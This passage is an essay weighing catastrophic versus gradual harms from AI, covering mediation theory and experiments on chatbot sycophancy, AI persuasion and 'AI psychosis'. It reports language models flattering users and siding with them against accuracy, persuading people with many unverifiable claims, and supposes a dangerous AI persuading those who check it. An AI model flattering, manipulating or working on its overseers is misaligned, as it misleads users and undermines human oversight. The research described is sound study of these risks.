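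The same arithmetic can support the other side. Suppose slow changes were certain to take away 1% of what makes life worth living, for everyone, for the rest of their lives. Across 8 billion people, that is also equivalent to 80 million lives. In general, a given chance of killing everyone is as bad, in expectation, as the certain loss of the same fraction of everyone's remaining life. So even a 5% risk of killing everyone would not automatically outrank a slow harm that affected the whole population severely enough. Supporters of the catastrophe-first view have to argue either that the slow harm is smaller or less certain than this, or that the calculation should count something besides the lives of people alive today.

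One reason to put catastrophe first is that extinction is irreversible, whereas a surviving society can usually correct the mistakes it notices. Another is that extinction would prevent future people from living. Bostrom's 2013 paper uses 10¹⁶ future lives as a conservative figure for an Earth that stays habitable. On that figure, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Preventing extinction would then matter far more than preventing slow harms, unless those harms are permanent too.

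The argument also becomes suspicious when the stakes are large enough, because it can then justify giving our full attention to any story with a probability above zero, including stories that no sensible person believes. Richards and colleagues compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the wager favours belief however unlikely hell is. They add that people who really accepted the AI version would want to bomb data centres, and that hardly anyone does.

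The point about bombing is weak because expected-value reasoning also counts a remedy's downsides and the chance that it fails, and an air strike on another country's data centres could start the kind of war it was supposed to prevent. The worry about tiny probabilities is serious, and philosophers have no agreed solution. Ignoring chances below some cutoff, say one in a million, can fail because a risk of one in a thousand might consist of a thousand separate routes, each with a chance of one in a million. A person who dismissed every route would have dismissed the whole risk.

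The catastrophe-first view needs a solution to the problem of Pascal's wager only if the probability of catastrophe really is tiny. People take a 3% risk of death seriously in ordinary life, and those who decline surgery at those odds don't think they have fallen for Pascal's wager. The argument therefore depends mainly on the estimates of how likely catastrophe is.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp attack this dependence as false precision. They argue that the probability of a coin landing heads comes from repeated trials, while the probability of an AI catastrophe comes from asking experts how they feel about something that has never happened. Entering those feelings into a formula made for measured probabilities, then multiplying by nearly infinite future generations, gives an answer that looks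 mathematical but rests on opinion. The formula also leaves out human dignity and justice, because no one knows how to enter them.

They are right that the numbers are opinions, but we still need them. A government that spends nothing on a danger because nobody can measure its probability is acting as though the probability were close to zero, which is also an opinion. It is more sensible to use a range of probabilities and check whether catastrophe comes first throughout. If only people alive today count, it does not. At a 0.38% probability of catastrophe, a certain loss of half a percent of everyone's quality of life would take priority, but at 10% the catastrophe would be by far the greater concern.

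The second part of the charge concerns which risks analysts include in the calculation. Müller and Spielkamp suspect that analysts prefer short causal chains, such as an AI system escaping its developers, because they can model them. In a longer chain, human rights violations wear down democracy until states can no longer cooperate against a serious threat. Müller and Spielkamp think this longer chain is comparably plausible but gets far less attention, though they admit that establishing how common the bias is would take empirical research. If they are right, existing estimates are too low for slow routes to catastrophe, and the expected loss from AI is larger than the usual takeover scenarios imply.

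## How a technology in everyday use changes the people who use it

The reconfiguration-first view depends on the claim that people who use any tool every day come to notice different things and act differently, even if the tool only ever does what they ask. Philosophers of technology call this effect on what users perceive and can do *mediation*. Without mediation, a flawless assistant would save people time but otherwise leave them unchanged, and the twenty-year case would be no cause for worry. But spectacles and clocks mediate too, so supporters of the view also need a way to tell harmful changes from harmless ones.

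### Heidegger on how things show up

The idea goes back to Martin Heidegger, who observed in 1927 that a person driving a nail attends to the nail and hardly notices the hammer until it breaks. Verbeek (2006), in *Materializing Morality*, builds on this to argue that a tool people have stopped noticing still shapes how they deal with the world.

Later, in *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger accepted that technology is a means to an end but thought this definition left out what matters most. He called technology a "way of revealing", meaning that it affects how things appear to people. In his example, an old wooden bridge over the Rhine left the river as it was, but a hydroelectric plant dams it, and the river now appears as a supplier of water power. He called things that appear only as stock on call for further use "standing-reserve", and the outlook in which everything appears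 that way "enframing". As 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) explains, he worried most that people would lose the capacity for any other outlook, and would see a forest only as timber, never as sacred.

Something similar can happen with an AI assistant. Suppose a woman gets a long letter from her brother and asks an assistant to list what she needs to do about it. The list is accurate, but she has encountered the letter as a source of tasks, and after some years of this she may open letters expecting tasks.

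Heidegger's version of the claim is hard to test. He considers the objection that people who use the Rhine's electricity can still admire the river, and replies that they see it only as an attraction on call for tour groups. If even admiring the river counts as treating it as stock, it is hard to imagine what evidence would count against him.

Heidegger's followers have applied the idea to both sides of the AI dispute. Thomson (2025), in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, recalls Heidegger's distinction between fear, which has an object, such as an approaching bear, and anxiety, which has none and reflects a sense of no longer being at home in the world. Thomson thought very little evidence supported the fear of an AI apocalypse, but he wrote before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which gave that fear a more definite object. Hecker (2018), in *Existential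 Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, argues that research on existential risk itself turns humanity's future into a technological optimisation problem. People who think catastrophe is the main risk could accept that description and still be right about the danger.

### Ihde's four relations

The American philosopher Don Ihde catalogued particular relations between people and things, rather than judging modern technology as a whole as Heidegger had. Bakker (2019), in *Don Ihde and generational responses to digital technology*, traces this catalogue to Ihde's 1990 book *Technology and the Lifeworld*.

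| Relation | What the user does | Older example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | Perceives the world through the technology | Glasses | A hearing aid that uses AI to separate speech from noise |
| Hermeneutic | Reads the technology to learn about the world | A thermometer | An assistant's summary of a report |
| Alterity | Deals with the technology itself | A personal computer | A conversation with a chatbot companion |
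| Background | Lives with it running unnoticed | Central heating | A filter that sorts incoming messages |

The online-course platform FutureLearn writes embodiment as (human – technology) → world and the hermeneutic relation as human → (technology – world). The brackets group the technology with either the person or the world. A woman wearing glasses looks through them at a tree, so the glasses are grouped with her. A man checking a thermometer looks at it in place of the weather, and he has to know how to read it.

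People move between these relations with a language model within minutes. A student might ask an assistant to tidy a sentence, then to summarise an article, and then argue with it about whether the article is any good. *Co-Disclosing the Computer* (2026) says that each interaction settles what the computer is at that moment, whether a calculator, a simulator, a collaborator or a messenger.

*AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) describes a feature of conversational systems that older tools lacked. These systems propose who should do what, and the user accepts, refuses or negotiates. For example, an assistant asked to check a letter may offer to rewrite it.

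### What users perceive and what they do

Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher who draws on Ihde and on the French anthropologist Bruno Latour, divides mediation into two parts.

*Mediation of perception* always makes some aspects of a thing more noticeable and others less so. An infrared camera can show whether a tree is healthy, but it loses most of what the naked eye sees. Verbeek's more troubling example is ultrasound. A scan makes it easy to measure the thickness of a fetus's neck, which indicates the risk of Down's syndrome. Parents who have the scan therefore encounter their unborn child in terms of health and disease, and face a decision they would not otherwise have had to make. This can happen even when the measurement is accurate and the parents are glad of it.

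An AI summary brings out claims and figures, because they are easy to keep when a text is shortened, but it loses hesitation, tone and the order in which the writer came to a conclusion. A manager who reads only summaries may come to think that her colleagues are more certain than they are. She perceives a world that a machine has already interpreted. The philosopher Soraj Hongladarom calls this "double mediation", a term that Anthony Longo and Olya Kudina mention in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026).

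In *mediation of action*, a technology makes some actions easier or more likely and others harder. Latour and the sociologist Madeleine Akrich use the word "script" for the behaviour that a design encourages. A driver slows down for a speed bump because it could damage the car. A road sign also slows drivers, but through its meaning. Verbeek thinks the difference matters because things can influence what people do without conveying a message.

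A technology's script can change what a person is trying to do. Someone buys a microwave oven to prepare meals quickly, and the household ends up regularly eating instant meals separately, which nobody had set out to do. An assistant that produces drafts on request could work similarly. Someone who wanted to write a condolence letter faster might end up choosing among three drafts instead of writing one. The assistant's design changes what is easy to do, as a speed bump does, and it also communicates in words, as a road sign does.

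Designers cannot fully predict how a technology will change its users. Inventors developed the telephone and the typewriter as aids for people who were hard of hearing or blind, and users found other purposes for them. Ihde calls a technology's capacity to become different things in different settings "multistability". Even a technology used as intended can have unexpected effects. Revolving doors keep out draughts, as their designers hoped, but they also block people in wheelchairs. Mediation theory therefore doesn't support claims to know from an AI assistant's design alone what it will do to its users. Finding out requires observing how people use it.

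### How an assistant becomes infrastructure

Verbeek's examples mostly concern one person using one technology. The effect on the user is larger and harder to escape once everyone else relies on the technology too. By then it has become infrastructure, a system so built into ordinary activity that people don't notice it until it fails.

Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, developed this idea of infrastructure while studying software for some 1,400 biologists who researched a tiny worm. They held that nothing is infrastructure in itself. The water supply is infrastructure for a cook making dinner, but a plumber sees it as something to work on. They therefore asked *when* something is infrastructure, and listed eight features. Infrastructure sits inside other structures and arrangements. People use it without setting it up again for each task, and it reaches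 beyond a single event or place. Newcomers learn to take it for granted as they join a group. It shapes the group's conventions and is shaped by them. It connects to other systems through standards. It builds on what is already there, as optical fibres follow old railway lines, and people notice it when it breaks.

The worm biologists' software never became infrastructure. Star and Ruhleder visited 25 laboratories over about three years. Most of the people they asked praised the system, but most had not signed on, and many used the new tools of the early internet instead. People can like a tool without depending on it, so the popularity of AI assistants does not by itself make them infrastructure.

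A firm of building surveyors can show how an assistant might get there.

At first, a new technology is an optional tool. A surveyor, for example, might use an AI assistant to write up her inspections. If the assistant is down, she writes the report herself and nobody notices.

Drafting with AI then becomes the default, because the firm buys software that opens every new report with a draft already in place. Surveyors may still write unaided, but they have to delete the draft first, and on a busy day few bother.

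Next, other people come to expect surveyors to use the assistant. Clients get used to receiving reports the same afternoon, and managers allow two hours for a job that used to take six. A surveyor who writes without the assistant now seems slow, although he works as fast as he did last year. New recruits learn to use the assistant as part of learning the job.

Finally, it is *hard to give up*. The firm has filled the time saved with more work, and its contracts promise same-day reports. An outage stops work at the office, and everyone can see what they had been relying on. Even if every surveyor could still write an excellent report unaided, which is a separate question, the schedule no longer leaves time for it.

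Nobody in the firm decided to depend on the assistant. The first user was freer to refuse it than anyone who came later, but had the least reason to do so.

Adoption surveys do not show exactly how far businesses are along this path. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Use across all American firms is lower. It rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the Census Bureau's question, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed the same month. Most American firms have therefore yet to report even optional use. It is also hard to infer dependence from these figures, because a firm can count as a user whether one employee drafts emails with AI or the whole business would stop without it. A better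 measure of dependence would be what happens to a firm's work during an AI outage.

People who worry mainly about catastrophes also have reason to care about growing dependence on a technology. A week-long blackout is so destructive because nearly everything else depends on electricity, and each system that becomes infrastructure adds another such point of failure.

### Persuasion, harm and ordinary influence

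Critics of AI often use "manipulation", "harm" and "influence" for what mediation theorists describe, but the words pick out different things.

In *persuasion*, someone intends another person to believe or do something, as when a hotel chain pays for an assistant to recommend its rooms. If the assistant instead lists only hotels with online booking, because those are the ones it can book, that is *mediation*. A couple planning a holiday will think the town has six hotels when it has fifteen, though nobody intended them to, and a guesthouse without a website may close. A rule against deceptive advertising would not cover this.

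*Harm* means that someone is worse off. Mediation may leave people better off, as with the infrared camera, or just different. A machine can also harm someone without mediation. If a delivery robot runs over a person's foot, it injures her but may not change how she sees the world.

*Ordinary influence* is much broader than mediation. A rainy summer or a cousin's passion for chess may change how someone spends the evenings. Mediation comes through using a thing and recurs with each use. The boundary is less sharp for assistants than for hammers, because an assistant can also influence someone as the cousin does, by recommending chess. One way to draw it is to ask whether the user is responding to a particular remark, which is ordinary influence, or to what the assistant makes easy every day, which is mediation.

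Technologies also differ in how strongly and how openly they influence people. FutureLearn's *Anticipating the Moral Dimensions of Technology-in-design* says technologies can force, persuade, seduce or decide for people. A coffee machine in a company's hallway makes informal chats somewhat more likely, which is a weak and hidden influence. A tall building with no lift makes everyone take the stairs, which is a strong influence but also a hidden one. An insurance company that adds an assistant to its website has the same kind of influence on its customers as the coffee machine has on staff. If the company then closes its telephone line, customers have to use the assistant.

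### Writing, spectacles and clocks

The concept of mediation applies equally to much older technologies that most people are glad to have. *Technological Mediation and Ethics* gives the examples of hammers, glasses and the fountain pen, which mediate what people perceive and do and so help change who they are.

In Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a god, Theuth, who offers writing to the Egyptian king Thamus as an aid to memory. Thamus replies that writing will instead weaken memory, because people who rely on it will stop exercising their own. He adds that they will read about many things without being taught them, and so will seem wise without being wise. Socrates then says that a reader who questions a written text only gets the same words again.

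The prediction that writing would weaken memory was pretty accurate. Very few people who can look up a long poem have learned to recite it. But writing also let people check a contract and follow a proof too long to hold in mind. The worry that readers would seem wise without being wise has held up better, since anyone can still quote a book without understanding it. Socrates's own complaint, that texts can't answer questions, applies less to AI assistants, which do answer, though not always correctly.

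Spectacles, which appeared in Italy in the late thirteenth century, are an easier case. They let a copyist with failing sight keep working for years. Wearers depend on them completely and often forget they have them on, and in both respects spectacles resemble infrastructure. Hardly anyone regards this as a loss, so dependence on a technology is evidently not enough to make it harmful.

Mechanical clocks spread through European towns from the fourteenth century. Many people had divided daylight into twelve hours, so an hour was longer in summer than in winter. Clocks made the hours equal and eventually made it normal to pay for labour by the hour and to blame people for being five minutes late. They also made railway timetables and factory whistles possible, and changed the lives even of people who owned no clock. It is hard to judge whether these changes were good. Someone who values punctuality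 may approve of them, but people acquired that value partly from living with clocks.

These examples show that saying a technology is changing us does not establish that the change is bad. AI might not turn out as well as these earlier technologies did, and the argument from earlier technology panics should be assessed separately.

### When is a change damage?

Someone who thinks gradual changes are the main risk of AI could try to tell good changes from bad by asking whether people have lost a capability, whether they would endorse the change on reflection, or how hard it would be to reverse. Each test is useful but misjudges some changes.

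**Loss of a capability.** By this test, a technology has damaged people if they can no longer do something they could do before, or if the young never learn to do it. The test's advantage is that researchers can measure such losses, and experiments on belief, skill and delegation can provide evidence of them. But by this test writing did damage, because people lost their trained memories. One could reply that literate people gained more than they lost, but the test provides no way to weigh the ability to recite an epic against the ability to consult a library.

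It also misses some cases. A man might ask an assistant every Friday how to spend his weekend and do what it suggests. He could still choose perfectly well for himself. If something has gone wrong in his life, it is that he never uses that ability.

Under the test of reflective endorsement, a change is damage if the people it affects would reject it after careful, well-informed thought. This fits the idea of autonomy as acting on beliefs and values that are one's own, meaning that one would endorse them on reflection. The test also sensibly implies that writing's effect on memory was not damage, since few readers would give up literacy for a better memory.

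People judge how a technology has affected them by standards that the technology may have changed. Suppose that years of AI-drafted letters lead people to care more about prompt replies and less about whether a letter could only have come from their friend. If asked whether they have lost anything, they will say "not much", and by their new standards they will be right. Their approval is weak evidence that the change was good, because their new standards would lead them to approve of it even if it was bad.

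Asking people beforehand does not solve this problem. Someone who cannot read has little idea what it is like to be absorbed in a novel, and Thamus judged writing by the standards of a culture that prized memory. People may judge a change differently before and after it, and they have no neutral position from which to decide which judgment is right.

John Stuart Mill suggested that to compare two pleasures, we should trust people who have experienced both. This is also a sensible way to judge AI assistants, and it is possible now because most working adults in 2026 remember doing their jobs without anything like ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In the twenty-year case, nobody under twenty-five has that memory. Researchers who want this evidence should collect it soon, while allowing for people's selective memory of their own past.

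**Difficulty of reversal.** A government that can't decide whether a change is good can still ask how hard it would be to undo. This question requires the least agreement about values, but the answer doesn't show whether the change is bad. Literacy is extremely hard to reverse, and nobody wants to reverse it. A bad change can also be easy to end, though ending it may not undo its effects. A teenager who confides only in a chatbot for three years can drop the habit but can't get those years back.

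A person can stop using a technology without reversing the changes it has made to society. Someone who puts away her watch still has to catch trains that leave by the clock. In the surveyors' office, a single employee could return to writing unaided only if clients and managers changed their expectations too.

This test measures how bad it would be to be mistaken, which helps in deciding how careful to be before adopting something. It gives a reason for caution at the default stage, when changing course is still easy, but it can't show whether the course is wrong.

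The case that a technology has damaged its users is strongest when people have lost an ability, those who have lived both with and without the technology regret the loss, and the ability would be difficult to regain. When these tests disagree, deciding which matters more is an ethical judgement that measurements of users can't settle.

### Description and ranking

Rosalie Waelen, a philosopher at the University of Bonn, thinks philosophers of AI ask too narrow a set of questions. In *Existentialists wanted*, Waelen (2026) observes that they mostly write about ethics and address their recommendations to policymakers and developers, while few advise ordinary users on how to live. AI is altering people's relations to their surroundings, loved ones, work and own abilities. Waelen holds that this changes what it means and feels like to be human, and calls for an existentialist philosophy of AI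 to help users make sense of it. In *Existence hacked*, Andreescu (2025) takes a similar approach to meaning, freedom, death and intimacy, and discusses, for instance, the promise of "digital resurrection".

This fits the twenty-year case better than the usual ethics of AI, which depends on identifying a wronged party, because the case has none. It also takes account of the endorsement problem, since existentialists never thought that anyone else could settle how a person should live. Its weakness is that advice to individuals works best while the assistant is optional. The surveyor may know exactly how she wants to live but be unable to do so because her manager allows two hours per report.

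A sharper objection to mediation theory itself is that it describes changes without ranking them. Postphenomenology, the approach Ihde founded, specialises in what *The Activist Potential of Postmodern Phenomenology of Technology* calls "deep description" of people's relations with technology, and avoids general verdicts. Postphenomenologists can describe how ultrasound presents a fetus as a possible patient without judging whether parents should want that. The philosopher David Kaplan complained in 2009 that the approach also risks being "naïve to power", because it focuses on the user and the device and neglects the companies and institutions behind them.

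Longo and Kudina reply that politics is already present in how people use these systems. Their example is people who ask ChatGPT to describe them. These users argue with the description, edit it and show it to friends, and so work out together what counts as a fair account of a person. Longo and Kudina object that some writers, including Eisikovits, treat users as largely passive victims. They also point out that gig workers have learned to use Uber's surge pricing to their advantage without seeing the algorithm.

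People do push back, but someone asking for a portrait of herself is unusually well placed to spot mistakes because she knows the subject better than any model does. A couple given a list of six hotels cannot argue about the nine they never saw. If users do resist, some predictions of damage become less likely, but their resistance doesn't establish which changes would be damaging.

Verbeek moves from description to advice, arguing that since technologies always shape what people do, designers should anticipate the effects and try to make them good. He discusses a proposal by the Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis to build morality into objects deliberately, for example with showerheads that save water. Critics called this an attack on freedom and a step towards rule by engineers. Verbeek answers that laws limit freedom too, and few people feel that the ban on murder insults their dignity.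 He takes the worry about engineers more seriously because design decisions, unlike laws, don't go through a democratic process. He proposes that users, pressure groups, companies and designers meet while a product is still in development to discuss how it might change its users as well as whether it works.

That would be better than leaving the matter to the developer, but it is only a procedure for deciding. The participants would still have to bring their own views about which changes are worth having. They would also need evidence about how assistants affect people, which reflecting on hammers cannot provide.

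## Perception: what people notice and take to be real

Experiments can supply some of that evidence, and several concern perception. Besides sight and hearing, perception here includes attention (what a person notices), salience (how much something stands out as mattering) and the sense of what is real and shared with other people. After a quarrel with his sister, a man may accurately remember every word she said but overlook that she had been up all night with a sick child, which would have explained her temper.

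AI systems could change what people perceive by selecting what reaches them, agreeing with them or persuading them. People arguing about AI tend to focus on false beliefs because those are easy to check. But people can correct a belief only after someone has stated it, and they can't dispute a consideration that nobody has thought of.

### Selection

An AI assistant selects what people see whenever it summarises a document, ranks a list or suggests the next words of a sentence. Users can't say what it left out, so satisfaction surveys will not reveal how the selection affects them. To measure that effect, researchers have to compare people who received different selections.

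*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came close to such a comparison, although its main subject was sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person or discuss that person's point of view. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, against 50% of those who had read an endorsing one.

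So a reply that leaves out the sister may make the reader less likely to think about her. The experiment can't establish this, because the replies also differed in their verdict, and someone who has just read that he was right has less reason to apologise, whether or not the reply mentions her. Both analyses were also exploratory.

Selection could also make people's views and texts more alike. If millions of people get their summaries from a few models, they will miss the same things and pick up the same mistakes. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) recounts how academics invented an eye disease in 2024 and described it in two obviously bogus papers. Language models later presented it as a real disease to people who wanted medical information.

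But assistants also adapt to each user, and Pollak and colleagues worry more about the opposite outcome, in which each person and chatbot form a bubble with its own standards of truth. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the task. People who ask for a polite cover letter want much the same thing and are likely to get similar letters. But when people ask whether a brother-in-law was rude, each describes a different situation, and if the assistant always sides with the user, the two relatives may end up further apart than before.

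### Agreement

To measure how often models take the user's side, Cheng and colleagues collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, eleven models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models included GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, which are old by 2026 standards, so the figure may be different for current assistants.

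Cheng and colleagues tested how such replies affect people in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a model set up either to endorse their behaviour or to disapprove of it. Compared with people who talked to the disapproving model, those who talked to the endorsing one rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. In another experiment, participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI system had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

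These are substantial effects for a single conversation, but it is unclear how much of them comes from flattery. The one-point gap could arise because endorsement made people more certain, disapproval made them less certain, or both. The experiments had no neutral model to separate these possibilities, partly because participants often took neutral replies for approval. They also measured only the intentions people reported straight after the chat, not whether they later apologised.

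Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues did include a neutral model and followed people for longer in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged the user's views, or none at all. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it twelve times over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering or had done something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so flattery could have done harm.

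The sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect on people's certainty or intellectual humility compared with the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other party more or consider that party's perspective less than a neutral conversation did. Much of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from the disapproving model, which could have made people reconsider. Or flattery may reduce people's willingness to apologise without changing whom they blame, in which case both sets of results could be right.

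Satisfaction with real social life did change over the three weeks. Participants with the sycophantic chatbot rated theirs at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is a fifth of a standard deviation, so the average person in the sycophantic group was about as satisfied as someone at the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, but the sycophantic group came to find that company a little less satisfying, which is a change in perception in the sense used here.

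Ibrahim and colleagues think the explanation is that participants compared the chatbot with the people in their lives. The neutral group felt clearly better understood by those people than by the chatbot, but in the sycophantic group this difference nearly vanished. That would make sense, since a friend has to be told the background and may have had a bad day herself. However, the explanation rests on correlations within the experiment, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The sycophantic group also didn't report worse emotional well-being.

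An effect this small would matter little to one person over three weeks. It could matter a good deal across hundreds of millions of users if it lasted or grew, but three weeks is too short to tell whether it would. People may well keep choosing sycophantic chatbots. When 500 participants tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one, and they tended to say it understood them best rather than that its advice was the most useful.

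### Persuasion

Unlike flattery, which mostly leaves people's opinions unchanged, persuasion changes them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at Oxford and AISI first circulated the largest comparison of AI and human persuaders, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, in June 2026. They analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

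The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows the average shift in points that each group produced, compared with an AI chat about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
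| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI systems that had beaten them and see what those systems would have written at any point in their old conversations. It did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. Among people who had initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group the human belonged to.

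The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, persuaders who made more such claims changed more minds.

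The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were very bad at telling true claims from false ones, and were about equally likely to suspect their partner of making things up whether or not most of the partner's claims were false. Someone who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes, all chosen by the persuader, can't check many of them.

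In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7p, and the AI system increased it by 21p.

These effects faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, most of them ten months after the policy conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the shift due to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift due to humans was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers detectably affected a new decision about donating. For psychologists, a shift of about two points ten months after one chat is notable, but it does not suggest that a single conversation changes how anyone sees the world.

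Everyday use involves many conversations, and nobody can work out their combined effect from this experiment. The effects are very unlikely to simply add up, since later chats would repeat much of what earlier ones had said. If they did add up, a weekly chat that moved a person 1.9 points each time would move them 99 points in a year, from one end of the scale to the other. The combined effect could be anywhere from slightly above two points to quite large.

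The conditions were also unusual. Participants were paid to discuss policy, for a median of 14 minutes, with AI systems that the researchers had instructed to change their minds. The result is better evidence about what a campaign, a company or a government could do with AI than about the side effects of everyday use of an AI assistant. It also gives supporters of the catastrophe-first view reason to worry, because an AI system with dangerous aims might use the same ability on the people responsible for checking it.

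The same ability can also make people's beliefs more accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in which dialogues with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. They also cite Luettgau and colleagues (2026), who found that talking to AI increases political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. These results count against any general claim that AI cuts people off from reality. But Costello and other colleagues have since shown that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories. The effect on people's beliefs depends largely on what developers and users instruct a model to do, and on how accurate the model is. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

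### Existential drift

Experiments like these record opinions and ratings. Some philosophers and psychiatrists suspect that AI also changes something more basic, the background of familiar things against which people form opinions. Their proposals are conceptual, and they report no measurements of the effects they describe.

In *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (May 2026), Nielsen and Osler examine "AI psychosis", the press's term for cases in which long conversations with chatbots seem to bring on or worsen delusions. They doubt this is a new disorder. People have long incorporated the latest machines into their delusions, and a case history from 1810 describes James Tilly Matthews, who thought a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him. But Nielsen and Osler do think chatbots could cause *existential drift*, a gradual shift in a person's sense of what is real and ordinary.

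Their argument starts from the philosopher Edmund Husserl's view that people find themselves in a world that is already familiar and that they take to be everyone's, rather than first meeting a neutral world and then interpreting it. The world seems shared partly because other people see it from their own positions, so they add to our view of it and sometimes challenge it. A chatbot can feel like another person confirming how things are, but it has no position of its own and mostly follows the user's lead. The user therefore gets the feeling of a shared world without the corrections that other people normally provide.

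A retired man might talk to a chatbot every evening about his street. He tells it that a neighbour didn't say hello, or that someone moved his bin. The chatbot treats each event as worth interpreting and tells him that his feelings make sense. After a year, the street feels hostile to him, and even a remark about the weather seems to need an explanation. Yet he may not hold a single false belief, since the neighbour did walk past and someone did move the bin.

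Drift is harder to correct than a false belief. If the man believed his neighbour was plotting against him, a friend could show him that it wasn't true. A feeling that the street has become unfriendly is much harder to refute. Nielsen and Osler speculate that some people would notice a growing tension between the world they share with the chatbot and the one around them. Others, they suggest, would notice nothing, because the chatbot's company would hide the loneliness that usually warns people they are losing touch with the world around them.

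Nielsen and Osler expect little harm to most users, for whom a chatbot is one voice among many. They worry about people who are already isolated or unwell. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues provides weak evidence about this. Flattered participants felt no less understood by other people than the neutral group did, and the effects that did appear were not stronger among people with weaker social networks. But averages over three weeks could easily miss a slow change in a few lonely people, and people who don't notice a change in themselves can't report it. A better study would last a year or more and include reports from participants' relatives.

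### Philosophical vertigo and the practice of disagreement

Pollak and colleagues, two psychiatrists and a computer scientist writing in August 2026, describe a more restless condition they call *philosophical vertigo*, in which people's criteria for deciding what things mean and what is real loosen. It has three components. People become unsure what kinds of beings exist, for example whether a chatbot is someone or something. They stop agreeing about which sources and evidence to trust. Everything feels urgent and full of meaning, as if the world were about to change completely.

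People could develop this vertigo from public talk about AI without ever using it. Pollak and colleagues imagine a household that hardly touches language models but still sees advertisements for artificial companions, warnings about deepfakes and headlines that read like science fiction. They cite polls in which about 10% of adults believe AI is already conscious. Using a chatbot could then unsettle people further, especially if they had already begun to doubt where the line between persons and machines lies. A person with this vertigo feels uncertain, unlike the man in the hostile street, who may feel sure of himself.

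The proposal's boldest claim is that the clinical delusions are the visible extreme of something much more widespread. Nielsen and Osler are more inclined to see psychosis as different in kind from milder troubles. A handful of severe cases can't settle this, because they would occur on either view. A test might have been possible in spring 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. Some people in online groups devoted to spiritual "awakening" through AI date their change of outlook to those weeks. If mild and severe cases belong to one continuum, both should have become more common at about that time, but Pollak and colleagues know of no count.

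Vertigo, as they define it, is also hard to disprove. They regard confusion about reality as part of the condition, and think a flood of confident opinions may also be a symptom. If both doubt and certainty count as evidence for vertigo, the idea has the same weakness as Heidegger's claim about people who admire the Rhine.

The legal philosopher Sylvie Delacroix makes a claim that is easier to connect with evidence. Pollak and colleagues report that she considers misleading answers less dangerous than the way AI tools reshape people's habits of attention, the settings in which they talk, and the practices that normally keep disagreement and uncertainty alive. A reading group, for instance, depends on somebody saying "I didn't understand the ending" and somebody else offering a half-formed theory. If all the members have already asked an assistant about the ending, they may have nothing left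 to say, even though each understands the book better.

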